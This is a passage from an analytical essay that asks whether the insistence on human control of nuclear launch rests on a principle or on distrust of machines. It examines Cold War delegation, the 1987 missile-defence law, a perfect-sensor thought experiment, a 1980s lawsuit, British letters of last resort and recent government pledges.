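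Delegation contradicts the claim that only the president decides, if that claim is about who would choose at the moment of launch. An American commander could have had to judge whether an attack was real and order the use of nuclear weapons, while the public believed that only the president could make that choice. Blair wrote in 1993 that the president had no physical monopoly either, because the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, whatever people believed about their presidents' codes.

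The version of the principle that requires the lawful leader to decide therefore holds only if permission given years earlier, by a president who might since have left office, counts as the leader's decision. The requirements that a person decide and that someone be answerable still hold.

Concern for reliability explains the delegation of launch authority to generals at least as well as a principle about who decides. Senior officers were a sensible choice if the aim was to have an attack judged well, and Eisenhower's insistence on certainty suggests that it was. Delegation continued despite McNamara's worry about commanders' mistakes, presumably because officials thought that not replying at all would be worse.

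The choice of people over machines in the 1950s is weak evidence of a principle, because nobody could have built a dependable automatic system then. The choice is stronger evidence in later decades, when the United States had a rocket that could broadcast launch orders to its missiles. That rocket was half of a Dead Hand, but Hines told Danilevich that a person still had to push the button. As far as the public knows, the United States never connected the rocket to sensors, although some analysts now call for an automatic American system.

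Soviet officers were not sure that the Americans had held back from automating retaliation. Danilevich thought that the United States had built the same type of system first. Korobushin described American airborne command posts that would use a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. Neither man was an authority on American equipment, but their remarks suggest that they did not regard automatic retaliation as something a civilised state would never do. If the two countries had shared a principle against it, and each had recognised that the other held it, these officers would have been less ready to believe that the Americans had built such systems.

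It is harder to say why the United States did not automate the launch itself. Its leaders may have believed that a person must decide, or they may have distrusted the sensors. They may also have seen no need for an automatic trigger, because commanders in the air and submarines at sea could answer an attack without one. The American record shows a consistent preference for human control but not how much each reason mattered. Delegating launch authority in advance also made the question less urgent, because someone would probably be alive to decide.

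Blair wanted to end both arrangements. He urged Washington to revoke any permission to launch without the explicit consent of civilian leaders, which sounds like the lawful-leader principle. But he also argued from the risk of error, saying that both arsenals should be relaxed partly to reduce the danger of setting off a doomsday system by mistake.

### A computer that would only defend

Missile defence separates the fear of a mistaken nuclear war from the objection to letting machines decide. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. One part would attack them in the boost phase, the first few minutes after launch, when their engines are easy to see and they have not yet released their warheads. That part might have to fire within a minute or two, which is less time than American warning teams take to give their first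 report, so the president could hardly have been involved.

Senators raised the possibility of computers deciding to fire at a hearing in April 1984 with Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Cooper acknowledged that computers might do so. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. According to newspaper accounts, Biden then warned that a president might make a mistake and provoke the Soviet Union, and Cooper replied that technology might prevent him from making one. Biden said this had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

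This exchange is about as close as a politician of the time came to facing the counterfactual test in public. Cooper offered a machine that would remove the error, and Biden liked the idea even less. That supports the principle explanation only weakly, because Biden may have thought that anyone who promised an error-free machine was unfit to build one, which would make his answer a judgment about reliability.

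In a defence authorisation act passed in 1987, Congress barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let a defence against missiles in the boost phase, or in the short phase after it, open fire without an "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level of authority.

If reliability were the only concern, automating missile defence should have caused less worry than automating nuclear launch. A mistaken interception might destroy a satellite launcher or a test missile and cause a dangerous crisis, but it would not itself destroy a city, while failing to fire at a real attack could lead to the loss of many. If missing a real attack were ten times as bad as firing in error, the rule applied to launching on warning would have the defence fire whenever the chance of a real attack was above about 9%, compared with the 99% that a cautious president might require before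 a nuclear launch. A legislature that cared only about errors could therefore have accepted a fairly unreliable computer, but Congress still required a person to make the decision.

The law is therefore some of the better evidence for a principle about machines, but the principle is modest. An officer, not only the president, could count as "an appropriate level of authority", so the law does not support the lawful-leader version of the principle. Congress also applied the rule only to defences against ballistic missiles early in their flight, not to all automatic weapons.

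The motive for the law is also open to doubt. Some members feared that an automatic defence would misread a harmless launch and start a war, which is a worry about reliability, with greater harm expected from an error. Others opposed the whole programme and would have benefited from a rule that slowed the defence in the phase where speed mattered most. The wording also does not specify when the person has to decide. An officer who switched the defence on at the start of a crisis would arguably have made an affirmative decision, and the computer could then have chosen every target by itself. On that reading, the law required no more of a person than Korobushin's version of Dead Hand did.

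## Whether the principle survives a perfect sensor

No government has ever had a machine it could fully trust with a nuclear launch. Distrust of machines and a belief about who ought to decide have therefore nearly always led to the same policy. The historical record rarely distinguishes the two reasons, but a thought experiment can.

Suppose a state has a perfect sensor. It detects every missile attack, never raises a false alarm, and correctly reports how many missiles are coming, which country launched them and where they will hit. The state's leaders know that it is never wrong. Nobody could build such a sensor or prove that it worked, but imagining one removes the first premise of the reliability explanation, that warning systems raise false alarms. A government that kept people in launch decisions only for that reason could now let a machine launch.

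Most people would still object to automating the launch decision even if the sensors were perfect. Lin calls using AI for that decision absurd on its face and writes that nobody has seriously proposed it. That is slightly overstated, since a few analysts want an automatic American system, and Lin's calling the idea absurd does not explain what is wrong with it. An explanation that applies even when the warning is certain has to rest on something other than the risk of error.

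### What certainty leaves undecided

The rule for launching on warning is to launch if *p > L / (L + G)*, where *p* is the chance that an attack is real, *L* is the loss from launching in error, and *G* is the loss from waiting too long. When a perfect sensor reports an attack, *p* equals 1, so the size of *L* no longer matters and the rule is to launch whenever *G* is above zero. No sensor can measure *G*, because it depends on what retaliation would achieve and on how much the leader cares about the people retaliation would kill.

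Even a perfect sensor would leave open whether to launch. Suppose, to use invented figures, that launching at once would save 5 million people at home by destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired, but would kill 50 million people abroad. Launching does more good than harm only if a foreign life counts for less than a tenth of a domestic one. Two presidents who fully trusted the same warning could give opposite orders if one believed that it does and the other believed that all lives count equally.

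Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, describe the gap between prediction and judgment as a general feature of AI in war. They use "prediction" to mean interpreting data about a situation, and "judgment" to mean working out which action best serves one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, much as cheap cars make roads more valuable. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. A perfect sensor is the extreme case, in which prediction is complete and only judgment remains.

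Part of the paper's argument would fail if the sensor were perfect. A Georgia Tech release about the paper describes people having to make moral decisions in "an incredibly confusing, fraught, scary situation", and a perfect sensor would remove much of the confusion. The paper's point about goals and values would still hold.

International law also requires this judgment. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, write that leaders need time to check whether an attack is real and to decide whether a nuclear response is due. The response must meet the legal requirements of immediacy, necessity and proportionality. A perfect sensor would show whether the attack was real, which would end the problem of "putative" self-defence, in which a state honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. It would not settle whether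 a nuclear response was proportionate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal but left open an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges divided evenly on this point, and the president's casting vote decided it. A count of incoming warheads would not determine what "survival" means.

One objection is that a leader could give the machine his values. He could answer hundreds of questions about imaginary attacks, and software could infer how he weighs lives at home against lives abroad. The objection is stronger than it may look, because American planners already exercise much of the judgment when they write the strike options, long before any attack. If they can choose the targets beforehand, a president could presumably choose among the options beforehand too.

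Learning a leader's values would be difficult, though. Leaders have good reason to threaten more than they would carry out. Soviet leaders promised to answer a single warhead with everything they had, while privately expecting to meet and discuss it. Software that learned from their speeches would have learned the threat. Even a leader who answered honestly in private might not know what he would do. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with a passage from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who denied that anyone could build a model of war that a commander could always rely on.

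But these doubts are still about reliability, because they concern how accurately the machine would copy the leader's preferences. If the machine also knew the leader's mind perfectly, the difference between prediction and judgment would show only that some person's values must guide the launch, not that anyone must consult that person while the missiles are in flight.

### Who would be answerable

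A demand for responsibility does not depend on how well sensors work. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. He argues that the designers are not responsible for the weapon's choices because they built it to choose for itself, that the officer who ordered its use cannot control what it chooses, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Since he holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

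One objection is that whoever sets the rule is answerable for what follows. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A president who switched on an automatic launch system could accept it in a televised speech.

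*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It rejects both Sparrow's argument and one by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

Who is right depends on what kind of system the president has switched on. If he signs a fixed rule, such as "if the sensor detects more than 100 warheads, carry out option three", he knows exactly what the machine will do, and he is as responsible for the result as a man who sets a trap is for catching someone in it. Sparrow's argument is about machines that make their own choices, so it does not apply to one that only carries out this rule.

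The president might instead switch on software that has learned his values. Because it could respond sensibly to an attack that nobody had imagined, he could not foresee what it would do, and he would be authorizing a choice he never made. Sparrow's objection is strong here. The president's authorization would give the public someone to blame, but Sparrow disputes that a person deserves blame for a decision he could not predict.

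Defenders of automatic launch can therefore answer each of the two arguments separately, but their answers are hard to combine. A rule simple enough for the president to take full responsibility for it leaves little room for judgment, and letting a machine exercise judgment weakens his responsibility for the result.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for the decision. Amoroso and his co-authors point out that an operator who overrides a machine will take the blame if that goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. A perfect sensor would make this worse, because an officer would find it very hard to justify refusing to act on a warning that was certainly true. He would have strong reasons to approve the launch and to regard the decision as somebody else's.

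After a large nuclear war, there might also be no court or electorate left to judge the president, whether he gave the order himself or left the decision to a machine. In that case, accountability would give no reason to prefer a person to a machine. It matters more after a limited nuclear exchange, when most citizens would still be alive and would want to know who had chosen it.

### The lawsuit against launch by computer

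In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, asking the courts to rule that the Constitution forbids launching by computer. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him. His complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that might launch missiles after an electronic warning but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that fighting had begun.

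The Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), an unofficial transcript of the appeal hearing, records two constitutional objections to launch on warning in peacetime. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war, and that it handed the president's power to wage war to a computer and removed his discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could resolve these objections by approving the policy, she replied that it could resolve only the first.

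The claim about Congress would be much weaker with a perfect sensor. Brisson worried that the United States might start a nuclear war by mistake, with no declaration, but if the warning is certainly true, the enemy has already started the war. One judge imagined foreign bombers over American soil in about 1940. He asked whether the president would have to wait for the bombs to fall and convene Congress before sending up interceptors or striking the bombers' airfield. John Penrose, the government's lawyer, said no, which seems right. The example assumes that someone has correctly identified the bombers, as a perfect sensor would identify missiles.

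The claim about discretion holds even if the computer is always right about an attack, because an automatic launch would still leave the president with nothing to decide.

A judge then restated Johnson's theory in a way that weakens this claim. The decision whether to strike "would be turned over to a computer", he said, so the decision to install the system was a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred. On this view the president does decide, but much earlier than people expect and without the approval of Congress. Penrose answered that Congress had approved by paying for the system. The judge did not accept that appropriating money amounts to approval.

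The hearing also shows how easily the two explanations are confused. Brisson quoted the Senate report on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to show that the danger was real. Later a judge said the plaintiff's concern seemed to be that machines are fallible, which is true of every machine, including cars. He mistook an argument about who may decide for a complaint about unreliable equipment, and Brisson had encouraged the mistake by citing the false alarms.

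No court reached the merits in this case. A district judge dismissed the suit in 1984, holding that it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the appeals court upheld the dismissal because it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists a further appeal by Johnson in June 1988. The United States kept the option of launching under attack.

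Another suit, against the deployment of American cruise missiles, met the same obstacle. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* reports that a judge dismissed it in July 1984 because there were no "judicially manageable standards." The appeals court agreed that questions of nuclear destruction belonged to the elected branches. Under that reasoning, the officials whom the legal principle is supposed to bind are left to apply it to themselves.

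Brisson told the judges that Johnson's suit against automatic weapons covered retaliatory missiles but not interceptors, even those of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Two years later, however, Congress required a human decision for one class of interceptors.

In *Delegating war initiation to machines*, Deeks (2024) expects that states may come to see automatic responses as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks. She argues that using them may in effect delegate the decision to start a war to a machine. Whether a leader may delegate that decision is legally complicated, and she advises any state considering such a system to check whether its own law allows it.

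American presidents did delegate nuclear authority to generals, but Brisson's word "discretion" suggests that a machine would be a different kind of delegate. A general who receives advance authority still has to decide whether to use it, so the president has passed his discretion to another person. If he passes it to a fixed rule, nobody has discretion once the rule is in force. This seems the best legal argument against automatic launch, though it rests on the US Constitution, which can be amended and which other countries do not share.

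### The freedom not to retaliate

A state threatens retaliation to prevent an attack. Once a perfect sensor detects incoming missiles, the threat has failed, and firing back cannot save the people the missiles are about to kill. Retaliation may still destroy weapons the enemy has kept in reserve or discourage a further strike. But if the enemy has fired everything, a person could see that retaliation may do nothing except kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and could refuse to launch.

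A perfect sensor would make a leader's refusal to retaliate harder to disguise. Today, a leader who declines to launch can say he doubted the warning, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the sensor were never wrong, he would have to admit that he had chosen not to retaliate.

The usual objection is that mercy weakens deterrence, because an enemy who expects it has less to fear. A judge at the Johnson hearing thought that the technology to respond would be "a powerful deterrent". Penrose agreed, and said that a missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and perhaps in 90 seconds a year later. A human decision would be no threat if the human were dead. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of policy briefs from the Australian National University, treats the loss of human judgment and the risk of unintended escalation as problems for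 deterrence theory.

How much mercy costs depends on what the enemy stands to gain. Let *B* be his gain from attacking, *C* his loss if the other side retaliates, and *r* the probability that it does. Attacking is worthwhile for him only if *B > rC*, so he is deterred as long as:

*r > B / C*

If an attacker would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as he could gain by striking, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. The leader he threatens could be 90% likely to show mercy and still deter him. But an attacker who believes he is about to be attacked anyway may see a large gain in striking first. If that gain is nine-tenths of what he would lose from retaliation, it takes a 90% chance of retaliation to deter him. Automatic retaliation adds most to deterrence in that situation, which is also when a mistake about the other side's intentions is most likely to start a war.

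The calculation assumes an enemy who weighs the odds calmly, and few people would want to rely on that. But governments do not generally think deterrence requires certainty. Penrose noted that the United States refuses to rule out striking first, partly because the uncertainty worries its enemies. A government that finds this uncertainty useful cannot easily claim that an enemy must be sure of retaliation to be deterred.

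A less discussed weakness in the argument from mercy is that a person who is free to hold back is also free to lash out. A machine with a rule against retaliating for a single accidental launch would follow it every time, while a president who had just learned that a city was about to be destroyed might not. Anyone who wants a person in the process for the sake of mercy is assuming that people in that position are more often merciful than vengeful. That is a claim about consequences, and nobody has the evidence to test it.

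### The prime minister's sealed letters

In Britain, a prime minister's decision about how to respond to a nuclear attack can take effect after the prime minister's death. The country keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of its four missile submarines, and the sealed letter goes into a safe on board. The commander opens it only if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government and killed the prime minister and anyone appointed to decide in their place. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

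No outsider knows what any of the letters said. A prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, and would never have forgiven himself.

A letter that orders retaliation satisfies the lawful-leader version of the principle if a decision made in advance counts. It does so better than Eisenhower's instructions, which remained in force under presidents who had not written them, because a British letter lapses when its author leaves office. Lin quotes a British promise to maintain "human political control" of the weapons at all times. The letters are presumably how Britain would keep that promise if its political leaders were killed.

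A letter that leaves the decision to the commander satisfies the version of the principle that requires some person to decide. It only loosely satisfies the version that requires the lawful leader to decide, in that the prime minister chose who would make the decision. Under this instruction, and the one that hands the submarine to an ally, the person deciding could know something about the attack.

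The letters make it hard to hold anyone answerable. Voters never learn what their prime minister wrote, so they cannot judge him on it even while he is alive. If the commander fires, the prime minister is already dead. The commander could in principle face a court, but he could cite a lawful order in his defence.

Because Britain's letters of last resort are secret, a prime minister can write "do not retaliate" in one without weakening deterrence. A state can therefore allow for mercy without anyone having to decide at the time of an attack.

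### A president's rule and a machine

Suppose an American president signs an order with the same content as a letter that commands retaliation. Under the order, a computer will launch option three if the perfect sensor reports an attack of a certain size and no president or lawful successor is alive. The order lapses when the president leaves office. The table compares the order with the letters and with software that has learned the president's values.

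| Arrangement | Some person must decide | The lawful leader must decide | Someone must be answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter ordering retaliation | Yes, since the commander can refuse | Yes, if deciding in advance counts | Weakly, since the author is dead and the letter was secret |
| Letter leaving it to the commander | Yes | Only by delegation | Yes, the commander |
| President's fixed rule, carried out by a machine | Only if signing the rule counts as deciding | Yes, if deciding in advance counts | Yes, if the rule is public, though its author is dead |
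| Software that has learned the president's values | No | No, since it only predicts his decision | Disputed |

The president's rule satisfies the lawful-leader version of the principle as well as the prime minister's letter does. This version excludes generals who act on their own and software that guesses what the leader would want, but it allows a machine to carry out his written order.

It is hard to maintain that a decision made in advance never counts as a human decision. A president who learns of an attack might order a launch in five minutes unless the incoming missiles turn out to be aimed at the open sea. A computer could check that condition, and nobody would say that the computer had decided on war. If the five minutes became a day, and then a four-year term, there would be no obvious point at which the decision stopped being the president's.

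The earlier the president decides, the less he knows about the attack. At minute 12 he knows where it came from, how large it is and what led up to it, but he knows none of that when he signs a rule two years earlier. A perfect sensor does not help, because it gives the facts to a machine that makes no judgment, after the president has already made his without them. The principle therefore has to require a person to judge the particular attack. A written rule does not meet that requirement. Neither does a letter that simply orders retaliation, unless the submarine commander judges the attack himself.

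With a perfect sensor, the commander could add nothing to a clear order except the possibility of refusing it. Anyone who accepts the letters but rejects the machine must value that possibility. Armed forces generally do not, since they train crews to obey valid orders, and an American missile squadron can launch even if most of its crews refuse. The strictest version of the principle best survives a perfect sensor, but it would require states to protect a freedom to refuse that their launch procedures are designed to overcome.

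## What governments and citizens say they object to

None of the seven governments that have promised human control has plainly said that it wants a person to judge each attack and be free to refuse. Most of their promises date from 2022 or later and set out a rule without a reason. When governments do give a reason, it is usually the risk of an accident, the need for someone to be responsible, or the authority of political leaders.

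### How the promise came to be written down

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that nuclear states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, was at the White House by mid-2021 and suggested that the United States adopt the rule. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalled Defense Department officials reacting: "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the rule got into the next nuclear policy review largely because the department had more important things to argue about.

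In McGuire's account, nobody mentioned false alarms or the moral standing of machines. The officials seem to have found automating the decision so odd that they saw no need to forbid it, which is how March and Olsen expect people to treat a rule that comes with a role. But someone who distrusted the AI of 2021 would have reacted the same way. The account mainly shows that the rule was settled before anyone wrote it down.

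Britain published its commitment first, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which promised to keep human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", according to the Arms Control Association. In July, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American nuclear policy review came out in October. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council who took part in the same interview, remembers the American review as the first such commitment by any of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. The British strategy and the joint paper both came out earlier, though he may be remembering the order in which officials drafted the texts.

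### Human control as a precaution

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They justified this only as "consistent with long-standing policy", which does not explain why the policy began.

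The paper lists the promise of human control seventh among nine ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, right after giving leaders enough time in a crisis and preventing accidents and unauthorised detonations. The three governments apparently saw human control as another precaution of this kind. This supports the reliability explanation only weakly, because diplomats would present anything on such a list as a way to reduce risk.

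The American promise has a similar setting, at the end of a paragraph about accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In the same paragraph, the department claims that American sensors provide "high confidence that potential attacks will be detected and characterized", then promises that "in all cases" it will keep a human "in the loop". The claim looks awkward for the reliability explanation, because the department seems to have trusted its sensors and still kept a human involved.

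This reads too much into the paragraph. The warnings are trustworthy partly because people work in the warning centres, and a government writing for its enemies and allies is unlikely to admit that its sensors are unreliable. "High confidence" could also be far below what a cautious president would need before letting a machine launch on its own. The words "in all cases" are somewhat better evidence of a principle, since they leave no exception for better technology.

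India's reasons are easier to classify, but they concern military AI in general. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* quotes him as saying that human judgment in military AI is essential "to mitigate risks and to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law". He gave no separate reason for nuclear weapons, and he may have thought the general ones were enough.

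Congress has also called human control a principle. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the 2025 defence act, it declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But it listed this principle among "nuclear safeguards", alongside the reliability of the weapons and the checking of commanders' messages. Its stated worry was that AI might increase the risk of someone compromising the country's most important strategic assets. A computer that accepted a forged launch order would be a security failure no matter who had the right to decide, so the word "principle" does not show whether Congress valued human control for its own sake or as a safeguard.

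Congress wanted a person to act when the country carries out the president's order. It did not object to machines near nuclear weapons as such, since in the same section it welcomed AI in early warning networks and in planning.

### Responsibility and the authority of leaders

Russia and China come closer to stating a principle. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. China, in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility". These are the clearest official versions of the argument that someone must be answerable, and neither depends on machines making mistakes.

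Both passages are about military AI in general, however, and the Chinese one does not mention nuclear weapons. It also includes another reason for human control of weapons systems, "to prevent unauthorized actions". These are actions the leadership has not approved, and a ruler who wanted only to protect his own power would be just as anxious to prevent them.

The Chinese paper adds that people, not weapons, should be the decisive element in a war. Mao made much the same claim in the 1930s when arguing that China could defeat a better-armed Japan. In that form, the claim is about how armies win and has little to do with who may order a nuclear strike.

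Russia went further in its report to the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Oak (2026) dates the report to 2 March. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* quotes it as stating that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons and that human involvement and judgment are decisive. Russia added that this approach remains "an absolute constant" despite technological progress.

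Of the official texts, this one comes closest to settling the counterfactual test. A government that kept people in control only until machines improved would have no reason to call the arrangement constant despite progress. If Russia means what it says, it has adopted the version of the principle that requires the lawful leader to decide.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of the Russian report. McGuire believes that Russia still has an automated launch system like Dead Hand. If he is right, the report is accurate only if switching the system on before an attack counts as the president's decision. The report also emphasises strict control by the country's "highest military and political leadership", as the leaders'-interest explanation would predict. But Britain, where prime ministers can be voted out, puts the same emphasis on "human political control".

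### Biden and Xi

When President Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which gives no reason for the agreement.

When reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why the sentence was included, he said that "you need to start somewhere" in reducing nuclear risk and that human control was a straightforward place to begin (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He described the danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

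On this account, the two governments chose the rule because it was easy to accept. That supports the AI Frontiers commentary's argument that neither leader would have considered automating the decision. It also makes the rule poor evidence of their values, because neither side gave anything up. They could have made the same promise because they thought machines were unreliable, because they held a principle about who decides, or because rulers wanted to keep the power themselves.

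China did have some objection to such promises, or at least to the setting in which they were made. Two months before its agreement with the United States, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding plan that called for human control over nuclear use, and China did not join them. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, as saying that the United States did not want autonomous systems "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", but he did not explain why. When a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he replied that the two countries had not had this agreement at the previous year's summit and now they did. He did not explain the change.

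### The stages that each promise covers

The scope of a government's promise to keep humans in control can indicate its purpose, even when the government gives no reason. A government that worries mainly about false alarms should want people to help assess warnings, so they can catch them. If it cares only about who decides, it can let a machine assess the warnings as long as a person makes the decision.

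| Text | Assessment | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | Covered ("informing") | Assumed to be a human one | Covered |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Covered ("informing") | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, for fiscal year 2025 | Not covered; Congress welcomes AI in early warning | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
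| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Not specified; human control of all "relevant weapons systems" | Human "ultimate responsibility" | Not specified |
| India, February 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Russian report, 2026 | Not specified | The president's | Not specified |
| US report, 2026 | Covered ("informing") | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |

The three Western governments' promise covers the stage where unreliable machines would do most harm, so it fits the reliability explanation better than Biden and Xi's does. But bargaining also affects the wording. Vaddi called the American-Chinese sentence "much simpler" than the earlier ones and said that getting the same sentence into both sides' readouts counts as a win in arms control with China. He would not call it an agreement, though Sullivan did.

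"Informing" a decision is also a loose term, and the American government plainly does not mean that only people may do it. McGuire said that people often misreport the 2021 commission as having recommended a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control, which he thinks "profoundly wrong", since AI will greatly improve early warning. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. So the promise must mean that a person takes part somewhere in informing the president, even if software has already sorted, merged and interpreted nearly everything that person sees.

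The wording has also become slightly looser. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its 2026 report to the treaty conference, it promised one "for informing and executing" them, dropping the reference to critical actions. The earlier wording required a person at every important step in the assessment, while one officer approving the finished assessment might satisfy the later wording. The change was probably just meant to shorten the sentence, but there is no agreed definition to prevent a government from relying on the difference.

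### Promises without definitions or inspection

The Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on definitions, limits or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. The usual starting point is the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, under which an operator must select and authorise each target. That definition suits a drone or an air-defence gun, but it does not specify how much evidence a warning officer should examine, or how long to take, before accepting a computer's assessment.

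Russia made a version of this complaint in its 2024 comment, which opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The criticism is fair, but it would be more persuasive if Russia had defined the "decisive" human involvement it promised in 2026.

The United States drafted a political declaration on military AI in 2023 that included a sentence about human control over nuclear use, but Kimball reports that the published version left it out. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. It urges nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that systems that use AI must remain under human control and oversight and must not "autonomously initiate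 decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The title refers to "possible risks", so the resolution presents the rule as a response to danger, although a state could accept it for any reason.

Even if states agreed on a definition of human control, they would still have trouble checking whether others followed it. They can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether an officer weighed a warning or merely clicked to approve it. To prove that its people have real control, a state would have to show its rivals how its command system works, and a rival could use that knowledge to attack the system. Vaddi calls each country's use of AI in its military "a well-kept secret".

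Kimball suggests measures that might be easier to inspect, such as keeping early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and having governments report regularly to an expert body. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also suggests independent audits. An auditor could in principle confirm that the two systems are disconnected, but not that the person between them exercises judgment.

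In the same article he urged Donald Trump and Xi to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to talk about AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the next exchange is due by November. The announced subject is too broad to show whether the two governments mean to discuss nuclear command.

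### Former officials on better machines

Official texts do not address whether the rule would still hold if a machine did the work better than people, a question that would separate the two explanations. Jordan Schneider asked Vaddi nearly the same question in the ChinaTalk interview. Schneider said he would rather ride in a self-driving taxi than with an average human driver, and that within five or ten years AI would surely gather and interpret intelligence better than "your sleep-deprived 25-year-old".

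Vaddi replied that this was probably right, but that "nuclear weapons use is inherently a political decision". He said the American system was always designed to have the president make a human choice, drawing on personal experiences, thoughts and feelings. If cold analysis were enough, he added, the United States could have put its war plans into a computer long ago, without AI.

Vaddi's view is better evidence for the principle explanation than any of the official texts. He dropped the reliability argument for assessment but kept the rule that humans make the launch decision, much as the distinction between prediction and judgment would suggest. He was speaking for himself and no longer had to defend a government's position.

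But he allowed for an exception, saying that the decision was political "until we see these agents be able to deal with that", meaning the domestic and international politics of a nuclear strike. He also thought that AI might become "pretty good" at predicting how people behave. If a machine could ever handle those politics, he might no longer object, and his objection would then turn out to have been about reliability at a harder task than spotting missiles. His answer can be read as a principle or as a very demanding standard of competence, and he may not have needed to choose between them.

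McGuire reasoned mostly from consequences. He said that taking people out of the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit", because the president's part takes only a few stressful minutes and the country has prepared for an attack that kills its leaders. He thought an automated system might make sense for Russia, which in his view trusts its soldiers less to carry out an order. Someone who believed that only a person may decide would not accept a less professional army as a reason to automate.

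Yet McGuire also insists that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons in war for the first time since 1945. After that, he expects AI to make many decisions, perhaps including some about nuclear use. "Once nuclear weapons start flying either way, all bets are off," he said.

Retaliation after confirmed explosions is the case that best separates the explanations. McGuire insists less strongly on a human there, although all three versions of the principle would still require one. His rule guards against first use. That may also be a principle, but it is closer to the tradition of not using nuclear weapons than to a belief about machines.

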